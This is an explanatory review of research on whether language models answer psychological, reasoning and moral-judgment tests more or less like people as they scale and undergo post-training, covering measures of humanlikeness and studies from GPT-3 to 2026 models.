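# Whether language models grow more or less humanlike with scale and post-training

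## What humanlike means here and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of mostly human writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems step by step.

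Psychologists, linguists and economists have been giving language models the tests they give people, such as memory tasks, reasoning puzzles, personality questionnaires and bargaining games, partly for practical reasons. A model that answered as people do could, for example, play the patient for a trainee psychiatrist or show how a population might react to a policy before anyone enacts it (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). The same ability would also help with impersonation and manipulation, a risk that *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) discusses alongside the benefits. It is hard to tell whether successive models are becoming more or less humanlike, because a model can become more humanlike in one respect and less so in another.

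Several papers use "behavioral alignment" to mean agreement between a model's answers and people's answers. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means compliance with human wishes and values, and a model can be well aligned in that sense while answering nothing like a person. The phrase "match with human behavior" is less likely to confuse the two.

### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model, which starts as a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across the whole collection of text, which was about 36 trillion tokens for the models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The result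 is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It will continue a recipe from its opening lines, but it may well follow a question with more questions, as a school worksheet would. Pretraining doesn't reward truth as such, so where people usually write something mistaken, the mistake is the likely continuation. A base model therefore contains a lot of information about human error. Later training starts from the probabilities the base model has learned, which are its human text prior.

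A recent base model already differs from a plain sample of what people write, since its training data is only mostly human writing and the mix of subjects is adjusted. For Qwen3, the Qwen team used its older models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code, and it raised the share of science, programming and reasoning material in a second phase of pretraining.

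Everything after pretraining is post-training, which usually begins with instruction tuning and then moves to preference training, the order given in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). In an early case, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from helping a user. For instruction tuning, they hired 40 contractors, gathered about 13,000 prompts with good replies written by the contractors, and trained GPT-3 to produce similar replies. People wrote these replies, just as people wrote the web pages, but the contractors were writing as a good assistant should reply, which is not how they would fill in a questionnaire.

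For preference training, the contractors ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model until its replies earned high scores from the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization, does not use a reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as training on pairs of replies to raise the probability of the preferred one over the rejected one. Both methods train the model toward what particular people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues say they trained mostly toward the preferences of their own labelers and researchers. Post-training can also overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training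 made the model worse at some standard language tests, and they recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining updates back in.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the rater with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu and Qian, 2025) surveys these methods under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model writes several attempts at, say, a mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer. In the variant called group relative policy optimization, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of its group. If two of eight attempts end in the right answer, training makes those two more probable and the other six less probable. The calculation does not include how often people give each answer. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through such training, to write out a long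 chain of reasoning before it answers.

### Larger models and newer models

Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. The best way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models from one family that differ in little else. Qwen3 includes six models of the ordinary "dense" design, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen team pretrained all of them on the same collection of text. Differences among the base versions should therefore mostly reflect size. Size is harder to isolate in the post-trained versions, because the team trained the smaller ones to imitate larger ones ("distillation") instead of putting them through the full post-training sequence.

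Comparing one model generation with the next involves several changes at once. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the Qwen team doubled the pretraining text, increased the number of languages from 29 to 119, altered details of the architecture, and built a four-stage post-training process that included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In the team's own tests, a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters performs about as well as a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion. If a Qwen3 assistant makes fewer humanlike mistakes than a Qwen2.5 assistant of the same size, any of these changes could be the reason.

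Post-training can also outweigh size. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has the same architecture. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need to compare a base model with its own post-trained version. Because Binz and colleagues made this comparison separately from the comparison of generations, they could see that newer Qwen base models predicted people's behavior better than older ones, even as the gap between each base model and its instruction-tuned version grew. Developers of most leading commercial models release only the post-trained version, so nobody outside the company can trace a change in behavior to one stage of training.

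### Right answers and human answers

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) uses the bat-and-ball problem as the first item of a three-item test of whether people check their first thought. Nearly everyone who gets it wrong answers 10 cents instead of 5. People who got it right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and no one had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, estimating that 92% of others would solve it, while people who solved it estimated 62%. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them undergraduates, 33% got all three items wrong and 17% got all three right.

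A normative account gives the answers people should give by some standard, here arithmetic, while a descriptive account gives the answers they do give. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) applies this distinction to post-training. Raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate replies, but people bluff and retaliate when they bargain. A model that learns from approval may therefore come to predict the behavior people endorse instead of how they behave. Training on checked answers would seem to push models toward normative answers even more directly.

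Greater accuracy can make a model more or less humanlike, depending on the task. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. On questions about stories in which a character is mistaken about where something is, people scored 98% and the models 77%, so improvement would make a model more humanlike. On repeating nine digits in order, people scored 33% and the models, which had the digits in their input throughout, scored 75%, so further improvement would make a model less humanlike.

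### Measures of humanlikeness

The best-known measure is whether people take the machine for a person. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, then decides which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. The result depends on who the judges are, how long they talk, and how the experimenters instruct the model. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* uses classifiers, programs that sort replies by their source, and measures human-likeness separately from what people prefer. This separation is sensible because a rater may well like a reply that no one would mistake for a person's.

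Psychological studies more often look for an average effect. If people do worse in one of two experimental conditions, the researcher checks whether the model does too. This is a weak test because a model can show the same effect as people and still perform very differently, as two tasks from Hou and colleagues show. In the n-back task, a participant sees a series of letters and reports whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which repeat a letter from a nearby but wrong position. Both people and models wrongly report a match more often on lures than on other non-matching letters, but the models also reported a match on 33% of those other letters, against 7% for people. In the Stroop task, a participant must name a color and ignore a conflicting color word. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' from 92.6%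 to 55.5%.

Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess Stroop errors shrank to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the excess n-back errors remained. Some of the difference between models and people may come from the tasks themselves, since the models faced no time pressure and could look back at earlier letters, and no people took the text versions. The study covered only open-weight models of up to 141 billion parameters, and only three of them reasoned at length before answering.

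A stricter measure is whether a model makes mistakes on the same items as people. Two test-takers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most items by chance, and error consistency, the measure in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance from the two accuracies, divided by the largest value that difference could take. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) applies it to a vision model, not a language model, that judges whether two views show the same object. The model and one group of people had identical accuracy, 96.18%. A second group scored 94.73%, so the two human groups would have agreed on about 91% of trials by chance. The error consistency between the two human groups was low but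 above zero, at 0.163. The model's was 0.01 with the first group and 0.08 with the second. With 550 trials and so few errors, each figure rests on a few dozen mistakes at most, but the example shows that equal accuracy does not guarantee similar errors.

People also differ from one another, and a model can get the average right while losing the differences. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models' answers to a shopping survey with people's answers. Several models tracked which combinations of brand and promotion people found attractive, with correlations above 0.85. But on how many items people would buy, no model matched the spread of human answers as well as a simple baseline that ignored the experimental conditions. The models tended to give one typical answer per condition. A model's errors can also vary less than people's. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) used a test of judging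 a person's mental state from a photograph of the eyes. GPT-4o's wrong answers were far more uniform than those of groups of people selected to match it in average score and variability.

One way to score the spread is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the human one. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses it to test two separate abilities. To test whether a model answers like people, the benchmark asks it the same question many times and pools the answers. To test whether the model can predict how people answer, the benchmark asks it what share of people would give each answer. Most general-purpose models were better at describing the human distribution than at producing it. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked second at producing it and last at describing it.

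The most demanding of these measures works on individual answers. Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They give the model the instructions and everything that has happened so far in one person's session, then record the probability it assigns to that person's next response. They take the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0 for a response assigned a probability of 1 and higher for less likely responses. The average over all responses is the negative log-likelihood, and a lower value means the model's predictions are closer to what people did. Shapira and colleagues also start with the model's probabilities, but they rescale those of the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", to add up to one, and then correlate them with what people chose.

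### A worked example

In this invented example, 60% of people answer the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents, 30% with 5 cents and 10% with something else. Three models give these answers with the following probabilities.

| | 10 cents (intuitive error) | 5 cents (correct) | Other | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 (floor) |
| Model X | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.23 |
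| Model Y | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.02 |
| Model Z | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.79 |

For model X the sum, with natural logarithms, is −(0.6 × ln 0.01 + 0.3 × ln 0.98 + 0.1 × ln 0.01), or about 3.23. Nearly all of it comes from the 70% of people who gave answers to which X assigned a probability of only 0.01. Model Y scores 1.02, so it matches people much more closely than X does, even though X is much better at reasoning. Because people disagree, a model that can't tell one participant from another can't score below 0.90 here, and it reaches that minimum only when its probabilities equal the human shares exactly. Y does only slightly better than a program that gives each of the three answers a one-in-three chance, which would score 1.10.

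A model can get a high score because it favors the same answer as people but too confidently, or because it favors a different answer. To help separate these cases, Binz and colleagues also counted how often the model's most probable answer was the one a person gave. X's most probable answer matches the answer of 30% of people, compared with 60% for Y, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain X's high score.

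Model Z and people are both wrong 70% of the time, so comparing accuracy alone would show no difference between them. But Model Z's mistakes are scattered over answers that few people give, and it seldom answers 10 cents, as most people do. Its score of 1.79 is worse than that of the program that guesses blindly.

All these measures are based on the answers a model gives. They don't show whether the model reached those answers as a person would, or whether the test was in its training data, which is very likely for a puzzle this famous. The measures can also disagree about the same model, and each can change differently at each stage of training. Whether language models are becoming more or less humanlike therefore depends on which trait is measured and after which training.

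## Reasoning errors that newer models stopped making

Some of the first evidence that language models make human mistakes came from puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022; published in PNAS in 2023), Binz and Schulz gave the largest version of GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology. In one, the Linda problem, participants read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People tend to choose it anyway, and GPT-3 did too.

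GPT-3 got six of the twelve problems right, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make. It gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three items of Frederick's test. It also answered that a small and a large hospital were about equally likely to have many days on which over 60% of newborns are boys, although the percentage varies more from day to day at the smaller hospital.

Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as humanlike, because a person could also have given the correct ones. But GPT-3 correctly answered two problems that people usually get wrong. One is Wason's card task, in which participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, whereas most people choose A and 4.

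Small changes to the wording produced some odd answers. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards in a different order, GPT-3 chose A and K. When they said that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green and asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, it answered 20%. When they wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, it still gave 10 cents for the ball. They class these as mistakes people don't make, though a hurried reader might miss the repeated "bat".

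GPT-3 had probably seen the famous problems in training, so Binz and Schulz also tested it on new tasks generated by a program. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance. When learning which of two options pays more, people deliberately try the option they know less about, but GPT-3 did not. It also failed a causal reasoning task altogether. GPT-3 therefore closely resembled people mostly on short, well-known puzzles.

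### Two hundred new traps

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 200 new problems to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the version of GPT-4 used in ChatGPT. The problems included 50 variants of each of Frederick's three items.

- Variants of the bat and ball used other goods and prices. If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more, the camera costs 20 cents, but 40 cents comes to mind first.
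- The second kind followed the pattern of five machines making five widgets in five minutes. The question is how long 100 machines need for 100 widgets, and the answer is still five minutes, not 100.
- The third kind involved doubling. If a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, it half-fills the cave on day 59, not day 30.

The other 50 problems were semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The intuitive answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. Software generated the first two kinds of arithmetic problem, and research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the rest.

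Hagendorff and colleagues sorted every answer as correct, intuitive but wrong, or wrong in some other way. For the illusions, a model might answer "Gaudí" only because it doesn't know where the church is, so they also asked it for the location in a fresh session. If it got the location wrong, they moved its first answer to the "other" category so that they didn't count ignorance as a humanlike error.

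For comparison, they recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person one problem of each kind. They excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or other outside help. The table shows results for the 150 arithmetic problems. Most figures in the "other error" column were calculated by subtraction. The last column is the share of answers that would need to change category to match the human split.

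| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | – |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 57 points |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 40 points |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 58 points |

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1 answered one of them with "a lot". Intuitive errors made up less than 5% of answers for every model smaller than GPT-3-curie. Curie answered 15% of the questions correctly, but these answers look accidental, because all but one came from the widget problems, which a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the question.

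The larger GPT-3 models, the davinci family, understood the questions and gave the intuitive wrong answer 70% to 90% of the time, while people gave it 55% of the time. On the semantic illusions, davinci-003 was much closer to people. It gave the intuitive answer to 72% and caught the mistake in 18%, compared with 64% and 26% for people. The 26% figure comes from Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, the preprint of the same work.

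Intuitive errors largely disappeared with the ChatGPT models. ChatGPT-4 made none on the arithmetic problems and caught 88% of the illusions. By the measure in the last column, it was as far from people as curie, which could hardly do the task. ChatGPT-3.5 made more errors of other kinds than intuitive ones, so it had become less like people in both its accuracy and the kind of mistakes it made.

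### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The older models replied with a phrase or a single sentence, but ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%, which might explain their success. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues told both models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, and both stopped writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's fell from about 95% to 88%, while its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. Both models could therefore solve most of the problems without written reasoning. But nearly all the errors that returned in ChatGPT-4 were the intuitive ones that people make, which suggests that it still had some tendency to give the intuitive answer.

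In the opposite test, an added instruction to use algebra led davinci-003 to write out its reasoning every time. Its humanlike, intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because other errors rose from 15% to 43%. More than half of the answers that avoided the intuitive error were still wrong, usually because the model had set up or carried out its algebra badly.

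Size probably doesn't explain the jump. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training davinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably about equally large. Preference training in general can't fully explain it either, because OpenAI had already used human feedback to train davinci-003 and its predecessor. But OpenAI did extend the procedure for ChatGPT by having trainers write both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations.

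Another possible explanation is that the newer models were trained on similar problems. When Hagendorff and colleagues put two solved widget problems before a new one, davinci-003's accuracy on widget problems rose from 2% to 92%. It needed 30 examples to reach 78% on bat-and-ball problems. Training on similar problems is a less convincing explanation for the semantic illusions, which share no formula, although ten or more examples did raise accuracy on them from 18% to over 64%. OpenAI publishes too little about its training to confirm or rule out this explanation. The models also received the questions in slightly different formats, and only ChatGPT was given a "helpful assistant" instruction. That may explain some of the difference in style, but probably not a rise from 5% to 59% correct.

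### Do other models and puzzles show the same pattern?

Intuitive errors also rose in models from developers other than OpenAI. In a companion preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave these models the same problems. BLOOM gave intuitive answers to 56% of the problems and LLaMA to 63%, both closer to the human rate than the davinci models were.

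Hagendorff and Fabi also tested versions of the problems without the features that invite the wrong answer. When they removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball problems, davinci-003 solved all of them. When they broke the repeated-number pattern in the widget problems, it got 86% right, and when they removed the doubling, it got 98% right. High scores are unsurprising on these easier versions, but they show that the model could handle the basic arithmetic and that particular features of the wording led it to the wrong answer, as they do with people.

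In *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a summary of their own experiments, Yax and colleagues report the same three stages in OpenAI's models. They rewrote Frederick's items, the Linda problem and a similar problem about a man called Bill, and presented them identically to people and models. Older models gave no sensible answers, intermediate ones made humanlike errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. Asking the intermediate models to think step by step helped, as did showing them one solved example.

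Yax and colleagues also found that only a few of the dozen or so models came near the human rates of correct and intuitive answers, while the rest did far better or far worse. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for models. Both findings complicate the comparison with people. When the researchers retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the models' performance had changed, sometimes for the worse, so a result for a named commercial model may not hold for long.

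The middle stage, in which models make humanlike errors, is less clear on a wider set of problems. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 tasks, repeating each task ten times, and checked the reasoning as well as the answers. Every model made more non-humanlike errors than humanlike ones.

| | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Humanlike error | Other error |
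|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 12% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 17% | 61% |

A few replies contained no answer. The "other error" column includes cases where a model reasoned correctly and then stated the wrong answer, which every model family did at least occasionally. The choice of task probably explains much of the contrast with Hagendorff and colleagues' results. Each of Frederick's items has one very attractive wrong answer, and a model that can read the question but doesn't work it out will tend to give that answer. Some of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tasks require calculating conditional probabilities, which can go wrong in many ways. GPT-4 still made far fewer humanlike errors than GPT-3.5, so the drop in these errors in newer models appears on these tasks too.

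### Probability puzzles in 2026

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested commercial models from eight developers in June 2026, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, each with and without extended reasoning. They mention, without giving figures, that the errors reported in earlier studies no longer appeared when they repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest models. Their main experiment used 50 ordinary probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 counterintuitive ones, which they reworded if they came from well-known sources.

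The models averaged 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 did best on the counterintuitive exercises, scoring 84% when it reasoned at length. Nearly every model was almost perfect on famous paradoxes in their usual wording, but average accuracy fell by more than 20% when Avena and colleagues told the same problem as a different story. One likely reason is that the models had memorized the famous puzzles.

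One of the reworded problems was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, though people tend to think it makes no difference. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 had each answered correctly in all ten of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's runs.

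In Avena and colleagues' version of the Monty Hall problem, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. It is better to stay, because the contestant's door is now twice as likely as the other closed door to hide the special sheep. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had only a one-in-two chance of doing so. Several models gave the wrong answer, which was to switch.

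Answering "switch" here is perhaps the mistake of someone who learned the famous puzzle and didn't read this one carefully. The usual human error on the famous version, where switching is correct, is to think that the doors are equally good. Avena and colleagues tested no people, and they report accuracy without dividing the wrong answers into humanlike and other errors. Their 59% result is therefore evidence that the models still get trick questions wrong, but not that they get them wrong as people do or that people would have done any better.

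Other evidence also suggests that the improvement is uneven. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a task like Wason's, the models were significantly more accurate than a human control group, except for ChatGPT in Russian. But they still showed signs of a human bias when they judged how common certain words are.

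### Typical people and careful people

Many people don't make the error either, as Frederick's results showed, so a model that stops making it has not necessarily become less humanlike. Someone who is comfortable with algebra and has time to check would answer much as ChatGPT-4 does. Hagendorff and colleagues compared the models with paid online participants, who got 38% right, close to the 41% in Frederick's mostly student sample. They did not recruit mathematicians, or give people paper and an incentive to take their time.

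The choice of comparison group can reverse which of two models ranks as more humanlike. In the invented bat-and-ball example in the previous section, Model X, which is nearly always right, matched a mixed group of people much less closely than Model Y did. If the comparison includes only people who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, X scores 0.02 and Y scores 1.61 (lower scores mean a closer match).

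The human percentages are averages over 455 people who each answered four problems. Some probably got nearly everything right and others nearly nothing. Each model's percentage comes from one model answering all 150 arithmetic problems, with the randomness in its replies set to the minimum. Davinci-003's answers resemble those of a single person who almost never checks an answer, and ChatGPT-4's resemble those of one who almost always does. Neither set resembles the answers of a population, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to simulate one.

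Whether a model seems humanlike also depends on how researchers count correct answers. Binz and Schulz counted any correct answer as humanlike. By that rule, 36% of curie's answers to the arithmetic problems were humanlike, 85% of davinci-003's and 96% of ChatGPT-4's. ChatGPT-4 is then the most humanlike of the three, but it is the least humanlike when measured by how far each model's split of answers is from the human split.

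An intuitive answer to a semantic illusion may not always be an error of reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that people often let small mistakes pass to keep a conversation moving. A person who answers "Gaudí" may have noticed that the church isn't in Madrid but seen no need to mention it. ChatGPT's tendency to correct the question could then partly reflect a different standard for a helpful reply.

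High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped resembling people. Better evidence is a difference that would remain no matter which group of people the model was compared with. If the questions that are hard for a model differ from those that are hard for people, as Yax and colleagues report, comparing the model with more careful people may not remove the difference. The same is true of mistakes that few people of any kind would make, such as reasoning correctly and then stating the wrong answer.

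Greater ability should make a model more humanlike on tasks that people do well, and there is some evidence that it does. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 experiments from 100 published papers on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments concern everyday judgments, such as who is to blame for an accident or what another person wants. They measured how closely each model matched people using R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

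Larger and newer models matched people better. Among models with published weights, fit on the text experiments rose strongly with size (a correlation of 0.81), and release date made no significant difference once Wu and colleagues controlled for size. The best model reached an R² of 0.59 on text, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Noisy human data don't seem to explain the gap, because when the team reran 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages matched the original ones at 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched them at 0.62.

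Wu and colleagues also asked whether the fit was low because models had become better than people, and they argue that it was not. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini matched people more closely in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. But these are only 11 experiments, and the team deliberately chose ones in which people come close to the best possible answer. We can't infer from them what happens on puzzles like Frederick's, where most people are wrong.

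## Human biases that newer models keep or exaggerate

Newer models usually solve the bat-and-ball problem, which has a right answer. But many of the biases psychologists study concern questions with no right answer, such as how much risk to take with money or whether to report a colleague. On such questions, several newer models have kept human biases, and some show them more strongly than people do.

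### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models' beliefs and preferences separately. They used a large model, a smaller model of the same generation and an older model from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Every model answered 16 questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Ten questions were about beliefs, meaning judgments of what is true or probable, and included Wason's card task and the fallacy behind the Linda problem. The other six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and to waiting for a reward.

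One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk. In the first scenario, you receive $1,000 and can then either take another $500 or gamble on a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and must either give up $500 or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Both scenarios offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about how much money they end up with should choose the same way in both. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same pair of choices as most people in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the safe option both times in every run.

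Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational if it fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk, or, for beliefs, the rules of logic and probability. They counted an irrational answer as humanlike if it matched the most common human answer, and as "other" if it did not. A correct answer therefore never counts as humanlike, unlike in Binz and Schulz's study.

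Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, by contrast, newer and larger models tended to be correct more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. The table gives the average differences across the four families, in percentage points.

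| | Preferences: rational | Preferences: humanlike | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model compared with older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger model compared with smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

The trend in preferences rests on only six questions. Each was run 100 times, but the large models usually gave the same answer in nearly every run, so the repetition added little evidence. The 22-point rise with size is not statistically significant. The sizes of the commercial models are also uncertain, and Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 although it came out a year later. On one question, about small probabilities, none of the four large models ever showed the human preference. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, as when they buy lottery tickets.

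Two further experiments tested the six models that accept images, using charts instead of well-known questions. In the first, the models saw 40 values of a randomly varying quantity and forecast what came next. People tend to overestimate how long an unusually high or low value will last. The smaller models did too, while the larger ones forecast the next value almost without bias. But the larger models made the same error when forecasting five steps ahead.

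In the second experiment, the models saw share-price charts and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show gains. In all three families, the larger model's choices were closer to this pattern than the smaller one's, though on the main measure the difference was not significant for GPT. On that measure, only Claude 3 Opus invested more when the eye-catching parts showed gains. The smaller GPT and Gemini models had a slight tendency to do the opposite, which was closer to zero in the larger models.

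Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test either. Heavier use of RLHF may have moved newer models toward human preferences, and more training data and computing power may help them answer belief questions correctly. All twelve models had gone through RLHF, so the first explanation works only if newer models had more of it or a more effective kind.

One of their attempts to remove the biases suggests that pretraining text could also contribute to them. Telling a model to act as a rational investor raised rational answers to preference questions by only about 4 points. When the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid these mistakes, rational answers to the three prospect theory questions fell by 29 points. The description of human biases seems to have made biased answers more likely, and pretraining text contains many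 such descriptions.

All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model, so we can't tell from these results whether the trend in preferences has continued.

### Moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. They compared chat models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would bring a greater overall benefit, they favored inaction more strongly than people did.

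A second study varied the wording of the question. In an invented example, one person might ask "Should I report my colleague?" and another in the same position might ask "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" A consistent adviser who says yes to one should say no to the other. Most of the models leaned toward "no" with either wording, so their advice could reverse while the situation stayed the same. People showed no such tendency. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-4o didn't either.

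The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The models again showed both biases strongly and the human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. On these dilemmas, the models were therefore not exaggerating a bias that the participants had.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for chat showed both biases, but the base model and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that the biases come from post-training, though the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't identify which step of post-training was responsible. According to 404 Media, the paper suggests that the biases come from companies' efforts to train models to behave in ways that they and their users consider good for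 a chatbot.

Such biases also depend on how researchers use and question a model. Omission bias nearly vanished in a study of digital twins, which are models set up to answer as particular people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold up. Cheung and colleagues' rewordings address part of this problem because they can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

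### GPT-4o changes its opinion of Putin

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the view they argued for. The change is larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, and small or absent when someone ordered them to. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. People can relieve it by changing their view.

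Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this procedure on GPT-4o. In the larger of their two studies, they ran 900 conversations in which the model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, an essay against him, or a control essay. They told GPT-4o which essay to write in half of the conversations, and in the other half they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then asked it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge of the world to rate Putin on four questions.

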